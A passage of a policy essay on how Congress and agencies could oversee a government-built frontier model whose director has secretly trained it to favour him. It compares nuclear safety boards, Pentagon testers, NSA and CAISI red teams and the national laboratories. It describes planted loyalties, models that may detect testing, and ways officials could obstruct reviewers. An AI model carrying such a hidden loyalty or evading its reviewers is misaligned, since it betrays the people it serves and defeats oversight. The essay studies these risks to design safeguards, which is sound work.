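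A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying their most advanced models unless they take part in an Energy Department evaluation program. Using an existing department would be quicker than setting up a new agency, and the Energy Department already has suitable computers and cleared scientists. This arrangement would work less well for a national model, because the evaluators and the director of the national model program could both report to the same Secretary.

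Forethought proposes spreading oversight across several bodies, which avoids relying on any one of them. But officials could refuse each body in turn by saying another had already done the review. A board with the power to license would at least make one agency responsible for the answer.

### The board that watches the weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model, has many of the features an AI board would need. Congress created it in 1988, after the nuclear weapons plants had operated for four decades with little outside supervision. Press accounts of unsafe working conditions and contaminated soil and water had prompted Congress to investigate, according to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

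The law calls for five civilian members who are American citizens and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", according to the DNFSB's website. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose.

The board has stronger access rights than most American overseers. The Secretary of Energy must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. He may refuse access only to someone who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need it for their duties, according to the board's April letter to him (DNFSB, 2026).

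#### Recommendations

The board can only make recommendations. According to AllGov's undated profile, the department had never formally rejected one, but it has since rejected a recommendation on the South Carolina tritium facilities.

An agency can also accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out for years. After a 2020 recommendation about gaps in its nuclear safety rules, the department promised to issue a new safety order by December 2024. In May 2025 it said it couldn't estimate when it would finish the order and two related standards, as the DNFSB (2026) told Congress in January. It had issued none of the three by July 2026. An AI program could similarly accept a recommendation to remove a loyalty from its model and keep using the model while it worked on a plan.

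#### Two disputes over access

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1. According to Exchange Monitor, the order put some facilities off-limits to the board's inspectors and required department staff to get instructions from headquarters before speaking to them. It also kept the board from making safety recommendations that covered the department's employees and contractors. A department official told a hearing that the board had other ways to raise such concerns. Board members replied that informal warnings might never become public, Defense Daily reported.

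Congress responded in the annual defense act for 2020 by narrowing the Secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirming that the board may see drafts and internal deliberations. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) later confirmed that the old order had contained restrictions that weren't in the law.

The DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals in the first half of 2025. In March 2026, two senior department officials instructed staff at the weapons sites not to give the board draft standards, and to send any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters and the department's lawyers. In July, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress about eight explicit refusals and another 17 overdue items that it considered refusals in practice. It called these the most significant access problems in its history.

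The refusals prevented the board from completing a review of electrical testers that help keep stray current out of nuclear explosives at the Texas weapons plant. Officials had paused their cooperation while they considered whether the board had jurisdiction. Earlier, the board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory, and in the meantime the department conditionally approved an exemption from its fire safety rules.

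Under the law, the board decides what access it needs, but the March instructions let the department decide first. The department has arguments for its position. The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work, and some buildings at the weapons sites are not nuclear facilities. Officials may also speak less frankly about drafts if outsiders can read them. The dispute was still unsettled in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board had been unable to get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and databases at the Nevada site.

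Congress had already corrected the wording once, so better wording alone would probably not protect an AI board. The department loses nothing by refusing, because its plants keep running while the board waits.

#### How the DNFSB lost its quorum

The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023 and regained it when Patricia Lee arrived in September 2024, according to the dates in DNFSB's *Press Releases*. The former chair, Joyce Connery, retired about five months later, leaving two members, Lee and Thomas Summers. Summers's term ended in October 2025, and Lee has been the only member since. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that her term ends in October 2027. She signed the July 2026 report to Congress alone.

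The President reduced the board to one member without having to dismiss anyone. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the board has not had all five members since before the pandemic, under presidents of both parties. Congress made the vacancies worse in the same defense act that strengthened the board's access. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the act stopped members in most cases from serving after their terms expire.

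The staff still inspect sites and can require reports from the department, because Summers delegated some powers before he left. But after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer make formal recommendations, as The Spokesman-Review reported. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The board replies that the duty to cooperate applies however many members it has.

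### The commission that licenses reactors

Unlike the DNFSB, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licenses, and running a commercial reactor without one is illegal. The applicant submits the design and an analysis of possible accidents, and the commission's engineers question both. People with a stake in the outcome can challenge the application before a licensing board, and the commissioners make the final decision. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees for 54 power plants, according to Hastings-Woodhouse.

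The commission used this power in 2022 to refuse an application from Oklo, a reactor start-up, because the company had not supplied enough safety information. It also used it in 1987 to order the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. An AI board would need to be able to refuse applications and order shutdowns too.

Congress left the government's weapons plants and military reactors outside this licensing system, but it has sometimes required a department to apply for a license. A 1982 law requires the Energy Department to get one from the commission before opening a permanent store for highly radioactive waste, and in 2008 the department applied for a license to build one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The project stalled for political and budgetary reasons before the commission decided. The law is still a useful precedent for making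 one part of the government ask another for permission.

#### Pressure on the commission and a way around it

ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Christopher Hanson, whom President Trump dismissed, was the first NRC commissioner to be fired. That summer, an Energy Department lawyer told people at a meeting to assume that the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". More than 400 people have left the agency since the President took office, with especially heavy losses among reactor safety staff. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the commission was preparing to drop a standard meant to keep radiation exposure as low as possible, after a push by the President.

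The administration also bypassed the commission. The Energy Department had long authorized a few experimental reactors on government property. In 2025 it extended this authority to commercial designs, some of them outside its laboratories, because the President wanted at least three running by July 4, 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had rewritten its safety rules and shared them with ten companies but not the public. The new rules are about a third as long as the old ones. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the department had published them by February. The department says they speed up approval without reducing safety. The companies it selected included Oklo, which the commission had refused in 2022.

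The board's power to license the model depends on how the law treats other agencies. If the law covered the Pentagon's use of the national model but left the Energy Department free to authorize "experimental" models, the program could move the weights to the Energy Department. The law should cover every federal agency and contractor, and state that no other approval can replace the board's.

### Finding qualified members

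An AI board would be harder to staff than a nuclear one because people disagree about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing members by their machine learning publications and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Candidates could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models, or from research organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. People who test new weapons for the Pentagon would also have relevant experience.

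Choosing members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk could also determine the board's opinions, because experts in the same survey who knew the ideas better tended to judge the risk differently. A president who wanted the model approved would call such a board biased, perhaps with some reason. Finding a planted loyalty also takes different skills from predicting disasters. At least three of the five members should have done hands-on work on hidden behavior in models. One of the others should have investigated classified programs, since a good engineer may not recognize an altered log or a rehearsed witness. Any four votes would then include at least two from the hands-on specialists.

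The supply of such people is probably small. Suppose that 1,000 people have done serious work on finding hidden behavior in language models, half of them are American citizens, 30% of those work outside the AI companies and the program, and one in five would accept a government job:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 30 people

These percentages are guesses, but the board and its staff might need all 30. A national program would also worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same group.

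#### Conflicts of interest

Many AI researchers hold shares in the companies they have worked for. Federal criminal law generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. If the national model began as a company's product, a member with shares in that company would have to sell them or stand aside. If two members of a five-member board stood aside, the board would be one vote short of the four it needs. The law should require members to sell such shares before they take office. Existing tax rules let appointees postpone the tax on gains from a required sale.

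Nonprofit researchers can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate their models, and an organization that depends on companies for access may hesitate to offend them. Former employees of the program would know it best but might be reviewing their friends' work. Barring board members from working for the program for two years before and after their service would reduce this problem but also shrink the pool of candidates.

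#### Pay and time to clearance

Members of the DNFSB earn about as much as the best-paid congressional staff, so an AI board that paid the same would find it as hard as Congress does to compete with AI companies for staff. Congress could set higher pay for the board's technical staff. The board could also borrow people from universities and some nonprofits under a 1970 law that lets them keep their usual salaries while they work for the government.

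Appointments take longer than the hypothetical case allows. Lee joined the DNFSB seven weeks after the Senate confirmed her, and her nomination and the Senate's review had taken time before that. The President nominates members, so Congress can't keep replacement members ready, but it can keep a reserve of cleared outside specialists. They could join a review within days or replace someone whose clearance the executive withdraws.

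### The powers the board would need

The board needs everything listed in the access clause from the start of training, plus a sealed copy of the model from each checkpoint. Its staff should work in the program's building all year, so they already know the systems when a new model is ready. The DNFSB's experience suggests that pausing the review period when the program refuses access would work better than adding another requirement to cooperate fully.

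A license is the natural way to give the board power to block a model. Approving a model would take four of five votes, and suspending one already in service would take three. But if each of the four checkpoints took 30 days, a new model would spend 120 days under review. Staff who followed the training as it happened could shorten this, but a government that believed a rival was only months behind would still press Congress to weaken the rule.

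Removal protection is the board's weakest point, because after *Slaughter* the President could almost certainly dismiss anyone with power over licenses. The quorum rule would make dismissal less useful to him. Letting members stay until they are replaced would also help, and would have kept Summers on the DNFSB. But a Senate friendly to the President could still confirm a compliant board.

### Three boards in the invented case

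Suppose Congress had copied the DNFSB, and the new board was down to one member. On day 1, her staff ask for the saved versions of the model. A program official sends the request to headquarters, where lawyers consider whether the board's jurisdiction covers training records. On day 30, the model enters service, and the staff add the request to the board's next report to Congress.

Under the published design of the Hastings-Woodhouse board, the director's engineers present their safety case before anyone uses the model. The case covers weapons knowledge, hacking and attempts to escape human control, and every result is good. Nobody has asked how the model writes about the director. Four members vote yes, and the model goes into use with a valid approval.

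With the adapted board, the review begins long before day 1. The staff have a sealed copy from the end of pre-training, and the engineers can't use the finished model to write training code until the board has voted. The staff give the sealed copy and the finished model the same 50 unfinished misconduct reports, changing only the name of the accused official. Only the finished model softens the reports about the director. The staff repeat the test with new reports, and on day 22 two of the five members vote no, which is enough to refuse the license. The President, who doesn't want to protect the director, dismisses him and has the program repeat the post-training from the sealed copy under a new director.

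If the model served the President, he could dismiss the board on day 23, but the model would stay off until the Senate confirmed at least four replacements, and the intelligence committees would already have the test results. His quickest alternative would be to send the weights to another department and have it approve an "experiment". That would be illegal only if the license law covered every agency.

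## Red teams from other agencies

Several agencies already employ cleared red teams, which attack government systems as an adversary would so that the owners learn of weaknesses before a real adversary uses them. The President could send these teams into the program within days, while Congress would need years to create and staff an independent board.

### How one agency attacks another

In 2023 the red team of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, broke into another federal agency through an unpatched server. Only a few people at the target knew about the exercise, and nobody else noticed the intruders for five months. Such teams work under rules that set out which systems they may attack, which methods they may use and who may know about the exercise.

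An agency can ask another agency's red team to attack its systems, or a law can allow the attack without its consent. In the annual defense act for 2021, Congress let CISA search civilian agencies' networks without advance notice, but not the systems of the military or the intelligence agencies. A presidential directive from 1990, which the President can withdraw at any time, makes the director of the NSA responsible for securing classified networks, so the NSA would be the obvious agency to attack a national model.

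Red teams that attack language models usually play an outsider who tries to talk the model into helping with a cyberattack or hides instructions in a document that the model will read. In the invented case, the adversary is the program's director, whose attack succeeded before the team arrived, so the team would have to play him. Its members could run a copy of the model with his account and usual documents, and ask for things he would want, such as a milder summary of a complaint or a reason to cut a rival's budget. They would then repeat the requests while posing as another official and compare the answers.

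A red team won't test anything its rules put off limits. A director who writes those rules can exclude his own account and the training records while inviting the fiercest possible attacks on everything else. Someone above him should sign the rules, and the team should choose which adversary to play.

A red team could also test the other reviewers. It could take ten copies of the model from before the director's changes, train five of them to favor an official who doesn't exist, and give all ten to the board's inspectors without saying which are which. If the inspectors identify four of the five and wrongly flag one of the others, Congress has a rough idea of how far to trust them when they report finding no hidden loyalty. Five altered copies are a small sample, and the director's methods might be subtler than the team's, but nobody has even this much evidence about a frontier model today.

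### Executive Order 14409

The government's current arrangement for testing frontier models covers companies' products. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for companies to submit their models. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

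The order requires the agencies to set up the classified measurements even if the companies object, but it does not give the NSA the power to demand a model. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless reported that there was no opting out of the NSA's oversight.

The administration had finished the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House still hadn't published it as of September 10 (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders can't check what the companies agreed to.

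The order would do little about the national model. It covers models that developers choose to bring to the government and doesn't mention any that the government builds. Its measurements concern hacking, so an accurate score wouldn't show whether a model slanted every report in the director's favor.

A second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, could apply more directly. The President issued it on June 5, and it directs the national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also directs them to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law. The word "steerable" doesn't specify who should do the steering. These requirements give the agencies grounds to test a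 national model, though the President has also told them to spread its use.

#### Criticisms that change when the government is the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, arguing in part that these centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. If the Pentagon ran the national model, however, it would be both the developer and the centers' funder.

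In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) objects that nobody has defined when the 30-day review begins or what happens when it ends. She wants a fixed limit, after which the company may release its model unless the government cites a legal power to restrict it. This would protect a company from officials who stall. A national model needs the opposite default, which a license would provide.

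Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. A company that disliked the NSA's findings could at least go to the press, unlike the staff of a classified program.

### What testers have been able to examine

The order promises the government "access" to covered models but doesn't specify whether this means the weights or just the ability to query the models. The Commerce Department's testing center, which had tested models for two years before the order, works under separate agreements with the companies. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft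 and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The published descriptions of these agreements mention evaluations and research but not weights.

Testers have had more access than ordinary customers. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the center and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested versions of its systems with and without the usual safeguards. Even without the safeguards, testers still learn about the model from its answers.

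Both bodies have also worked with models whose weights they could access. The American center published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. British institute staff took part in the sandbagging contest described earlier, where auditors could study the models' internal activity, but the organizers had prepared those models for the contest. It is not publicly known whether any company has given either body the weights of an unreleased frontier model. A law that promised agencies the same access to the national model as these testers get might therefore only let them type questions into it.

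### The testing center's year

The center's history in 2026 suggests how much independence a testing agency can keep inside the executive branch. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

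CAISI is small and well regarded. It has roughly 30 staff, according to Gold in CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

Thirty people would be stretched even without a national model to examine. The center has agreements with five companies. If each company submitted a new model every two months and each review took 30 days, the center would have this much to do in a year:

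5 companies × 6 models × 30 days = 900 days of review

That means two or three reviews would be under way at any time, with about 12 people on each, if managers also tested models and nobody took leave.

#### From April to November

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director and was out within days. The White House asked him to resign, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials connected this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. A Commerce Department official instead told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and her sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process. The department chose Chris Fall, who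 had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

In May the center announced its three new agreements, then deleted the announcement a few days later. CNN's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. In June, after the President signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments. The center kept testing models internally. Gold reports that the White House also kept it out of interagency meetings.

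Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October, *The Information* reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of that report, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center.

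On November 8, the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, in which two unnamed former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center and sent a general statement about American leadership in AI.

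#### What this says about independence

None of these reports describes an official changing a test result, and much of what they describe comes from unnamed sources in a bureaucratic fight. Some of the events may have had ordinary causes, such as the need to keep hacking methods secret or to get several agencies to agree. The center's experience also concerns companies' models, and the administration might have more to hide about a model of its own.

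Still, the White House gained considerable control over the center in seven months without any change in the law. For a national model, the ban on publishing would matter least, since the findings would be secret anyway. Exclusion from meetings would do more damage, because a testing team that finds a loyalty in the model has to tell someone who can act on it. An informal instruction to report to the White House would be worse still if the model were loyal to someone there.

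The center didn't have much influence either, despite its skill. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for 19 days. The center is part of that department and seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. The Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed for the models' return. No law required any of these officials to listen to the center's testers.

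A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's duties into law and authorize up to $20 million in funding. That would make the center harder to abolish, but after *Slaughter*, it probably wouldn't stop a President from dismissing the director.

The British institute has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer finds it more influential than the American center. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their newest models listed several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by the center, though that partly depends on what the companies chose to print. The institute's influence comes from its closeness to the government. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Those connections are useful when officials want to know about a company's model, but if Britain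 built a national model, the prime minister's adviser would be helping to run the body that checked it.

### A tester whose report the law requires

The Pentagon has a stronger arrangement for testing weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it suspected the armed services were too lenient with weapons they wanted to buy. The director has a legal right to any Pentagon records the director considers necessary, and reports to the Secretary of Defense without going through the officials who buy weapons.

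A major weapon starts in low-rate production, which supplies enough units for realistic trials. The Pentagon can't decide to go beyond low-rate production until the Secretary and the defense committees of Congress have the director's report on whether the trials were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This resembles a report-and-wait rule with no fixed waiting period. The report doesn't have to be favorable, so the Pentagon may buy a weapon that the director considers unsuitable.

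The rule allows low-rate production before the report, and this exception can be large. When the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, the manufacturer had already delivered around 1,000 of the aircraft under the low-rate stage. A model could do its harm with a single copy, so a law that applied this rule to the national model would have to require the report before any use at all.

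The President may remove the director at any time and need only tell Congress why. The executive can also weaken the office without removing the director. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support, though the director's legal duties stayed the same. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and nonessential work.

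For a national model, the equivalent would be a red team that must still report before deployment but has lost the staff who can interpret a model's internal activity. It would report on time, based on the model's answers to questions. A law could guard against this by listing the tests a report must contain, including tests on the weights, and by treating a report without them as not submitted.

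### Skill, speed and rivalry

The agencies' best argument is that they could start immediately. The NSA has people with clearances, secure buildings and long experience of breaking into computer systems. The testing center has people who understand language models. Gold reports that some officials want to send all model testing through the NSA, while others think that only the center has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the model is classified, so a joint team could combine the NSA's security experience with the center's knowledge of language models.

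Agencies can also use material that no outside tester would have. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The same is true of testing a model's loyalty, because the most convincing tests use genuine complaints and budget requests, which the agencies already hold.

Supporters of interagency testing might add that rivalry gives agencies a motive to find faults in each other's models. The NSA might enjoy showing that another agency's expensive model was corrupt, but it is part of the Pentagon, so it would have little reason to embarrass a Pentagon program. It would also be among the model's main users, and an agency that has waited months for a better tool may not look hard for reasons to send it back.

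Rivalry could also discourage an agency from reporting problems. Officials spent much of 2026 competing to control the testing of models. Some resented Cairncross for giving a new group the work that the center was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal article. An agency needs the President's favor to win that kind of contest, and it could lose that favor by reporting that his preferred program had produced a disloyal model.

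### Access, blocking and dismissal

An agency's red team would need the same access as any other reviewer. It could get that access faster, because the President can order the program to admit it, while a new team from outside the executive branch could face months of argument over clearances and jurisdiction. But a President can reverse such an order just as quickly, so the right to enter should come from the access clause in a law, and the President's order should be the fast way to carry it out.

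No agency now has the power to block a national model. The export controls that stopped Anthropic's models for 19 days restrict what companies may share with foreigners, so they could not stop a model that never leaves the American government. Congress could change this fairly easily. Members of a red team are executive officials, so *Bowsher* would allow Congress to let the team's head issue a spending certificate or a license. A required report like the weapons tester's would be a milder alternative, and would still keep the model off until someone had examined it.

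The agencies fail on protection from dismissal. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, without giving a public reason. In November 2026 he replaced Cairncross, who had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job and Davies had them. She may well be better at it, but if the Pentagon were running a secret national model, an important official in AI testing would have come straight from the department under review.

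The President's new Super Intelligence Force has the same problem. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with help from the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the President and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In the invented case, Clayton's agencies would be the model's customers. Every official who could order the test, carry it out or act on the result would work for the same President as the program's director.

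Drawing the team from several departments would help protect it from interference by anyone below the President. If the members came from the NSA, the testing center and the Energy Department, whose laboratories also test AI models, no single Secretary could recall them all. The President could still call off the test.

### The invented case

Under the arrangements of late 2026, nobody has to test the model, but suppose the President asks the NSA to do it. Its team arrives on day 3 with permission to question the model for 27 days, under rules approved by the program's director. The team plays foreign hackers and finds that a cleverly worded document can make the model reveal a secret to someone without the right clearance. The program's engineers fix this in a week. The team reports that a serious flaw was found and fixed, and the model enters service on day 30 still loyal to the director.

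Suppose instead that a law gives a joint team the weights and lets it write its own rules. The members enter on day 1 because they already have clearances and reserved places on the access list. One member plays the director while testing the model, and by day 12 she has noticed that it responds more kindly to the director than to anyone else she has played. Her colleagues spend six days repeating the test on an earlier version. The report reaches the President and the intelligence committees on day 18. The President telephones the Secretary of Defense, and the director is out of the building that evening.

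If the model favored the President, one of his aides might hear about the team's early results on day 12. The NSA could then recall its people, citing an urgent need elsewhere, and the testing center could recall its own. Nobody would have been dismissed, so no law on removals would apply and the committees would receive no notice of a vacancy. They would also receive no report, because the test would be unfinished. The notice and quorum rules proposed for a board would therefore also have to cover staff on loan.

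## National laboratories

Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories do classified government work, but most work for private contractors, so an agency head couldn't recall them as he could a red team on loan. They also have long experience assessing something that nobody is allowed to test in full. Every year, without detonating a weapon, they tell the President whether American nuclear weapons would work.

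The US government owns the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts of American warheads. Sandia, mainly in New Mexico, designs most of the other parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, funds and supervises these three. The three laboratories have cleared staff, guarded buildings and supercomputers on classified networks.

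The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, laboratory scientists have taken sample weapons apart, tested the components, and compared computer simulations with records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. They express their confidence partly as a ratio. Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the second, and the simulations predict 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30 and the uncertainty is 10:

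30 ÷ 10 = 3

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the weapon will work. As the ratio falls toward 1, the scientists have to reduce the uncertainty or recommend a repair.

### The yearly stockpile assessment

Congress wrote the assessment into law in 2002. The provision was section 2525 of Title 50 until 2025, when Congress moved it to Title 10. The current text in the U.S. Code, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, makes the head of each weapons laboratory personally responsible for assessing the warheads it looks after. The commander of Strategic Command, who would use the weapons in a war, makes a separate assessment.

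Each laboratory head must appoint a red team that includes experts from both of the other weapons laboratories. The team reviews and challenges the assessment, then gives its findings to the laboratory head. The NNSA may also set up what the law calls a dual validation team. For a Los Alamos warhead, this would be a group from Livermore that does its own calculations and experiments. The group has a right to the inspection records and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, including those Los Alamos designed.

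The reports then follow a fixed route:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | Laboratory heads and the commander | Report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense, and to a joint council of the two departments |
| February 1 | Both Secretaries | Send the reports to the President "without change" |
| March 15 | The President | Forward everything to Congress |
| March 30 | Laboratory heads and the commander | Brief the defense committees, if the President has forwarded nothing |

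The Secretaries and the President may add their own comments and conclusions, but the Secretaries may not edit the reports. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* likewise describes the letters as reaching the President unaltered. If the President withholds them, Congress hears from the people who wrote them.

The red team's findings have less protection. They go to the laboratory head whose work the team has just challenged, and the head gives the Secretary only a "concise summary" and a discussion of them. The head could reduce ten pages of doubts to two mild sentences without breaking the rule against changes, which applies only after the head submits the report.

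The assessment is also only advice. If a laboratory head reports that a warhead is unreliable, it stays in service until someone with authority decides otherwise.

### From warheads to weights

Much of this procedure would suit a national model. A named scientist would sign a judgment, rivals with access to all the data would challenge it, and the scientist's superiors could not rewrite it. Two smaller requirements would be as useful. The report must disclose anything that made an accurate judgment harder, so a reviewer under a similar law would have to tell Congress about missing training records. A laboratory head who thinks an underground test is necessary must name the test and explain why other methods would not be enough. A model reviewer could be required to name the access it lacked, such as permission to retrain a copy, and say which questions it could settle with that access.

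The science of evaluating warheads is harder to transfer to AI models. A warhead has a fixed design and one purpose, and physicists know which quantities determine whether it works. A model has an enormous range of possible inputs, and its developers may change the weights every week. Unlike a warhead, it may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

Suppose reviewers have the model summarize two versions of each of 400 complaints, one about the director and one about another official, and rate how serious each summary sounds from one to ten. They decide in advance that an average difference of half a point would be unacceptable. They measure a difference of 0.1, with an uncertainty of 0.2. That is 0.4 below the limit, and dividing this margin by the uncertainty gives a comfortable ratio of 2.

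But the loyalty may appear only when a complaint mentions the director's budget, and only four of the 400 do. If the model softened each of those four by five points, the average would move by 0.05, so a correct calculation could still miss the disloyalty. Physicists know which part of a warhead to measure, but there is no equivalent theory for locating loyalties in a language model.

### Work with companies' models

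The laboratories' work on AI began with their knowledge of weapons. By August 2025 the NNSA had worked with Anthropic for over a year on ways to use its Claude models safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations, such as a spy asking about bombs, from harmless ones, such as a scientist asking about reactors. It was 96% accurate in early tests. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic wanted help because the information is so sensitive that a private company can't easily judge nuclear risks alone.

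The classifier checks what users ask for, not whom a model serves. The arrangement was also vulnerable to politics. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump told federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and that the Energy Department began reviewing its contracts with the company.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. About 15,000 laboratory scientists would get access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers from all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

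A model on an isolated network can't call on its developer's servers, so its weights have to be on the machine. This arrangement is the best available precedent for holding a frontier model's weights in a government laboratory. But holding the weights doesn't give a laboratory permission to study them, and the announcements describe using the model for research, not examining its weights for hidden behavior. Engadget also reports that cleared OpenAI researchers would review selected uses of the models, which means the developer would check the laboratories' work. A reviewer of the national model would instead check the developer's work.

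The laboratories have since moved toward models they can store and modify themselves. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI agreed in May 2026 to provide models whose weights anyone can download. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced a family of open models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the company Arcee. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years and run it without depending on a company. A reviewer would also need preserved versions for comparison.

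Livermore has also built a testbed, Mjölnir, for attacking models. Utilities, equipment makers and laboratories can upload a model and measure how easily someone could manipulate it or extract private information from it, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Submission is voluntary, as it is for companies under the federal testing framework, and the tests look for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. The engineers could add tests for a planted loyalty, but they would still need a legal right to access a model whose owner did not want to submit it.

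### The Genesis Mission's conflict of interest

If the government trained a national model from scratch, the laboratories would be an obvious place to do it. The Genesis Mission has already given them part of that job. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the President's order, requires the Energy Secretary to run a platform that includes the laboratories' supercomputers and can support large-scale model training. The Secretary may put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. A yearly report goes to the President through his science adviser and budget director. It must cover six subjects, including scientific results and partnerships with industry, but the order doesn't require an assessment of whether the models are safe or honest, and doesn't require the report to go to Congress.

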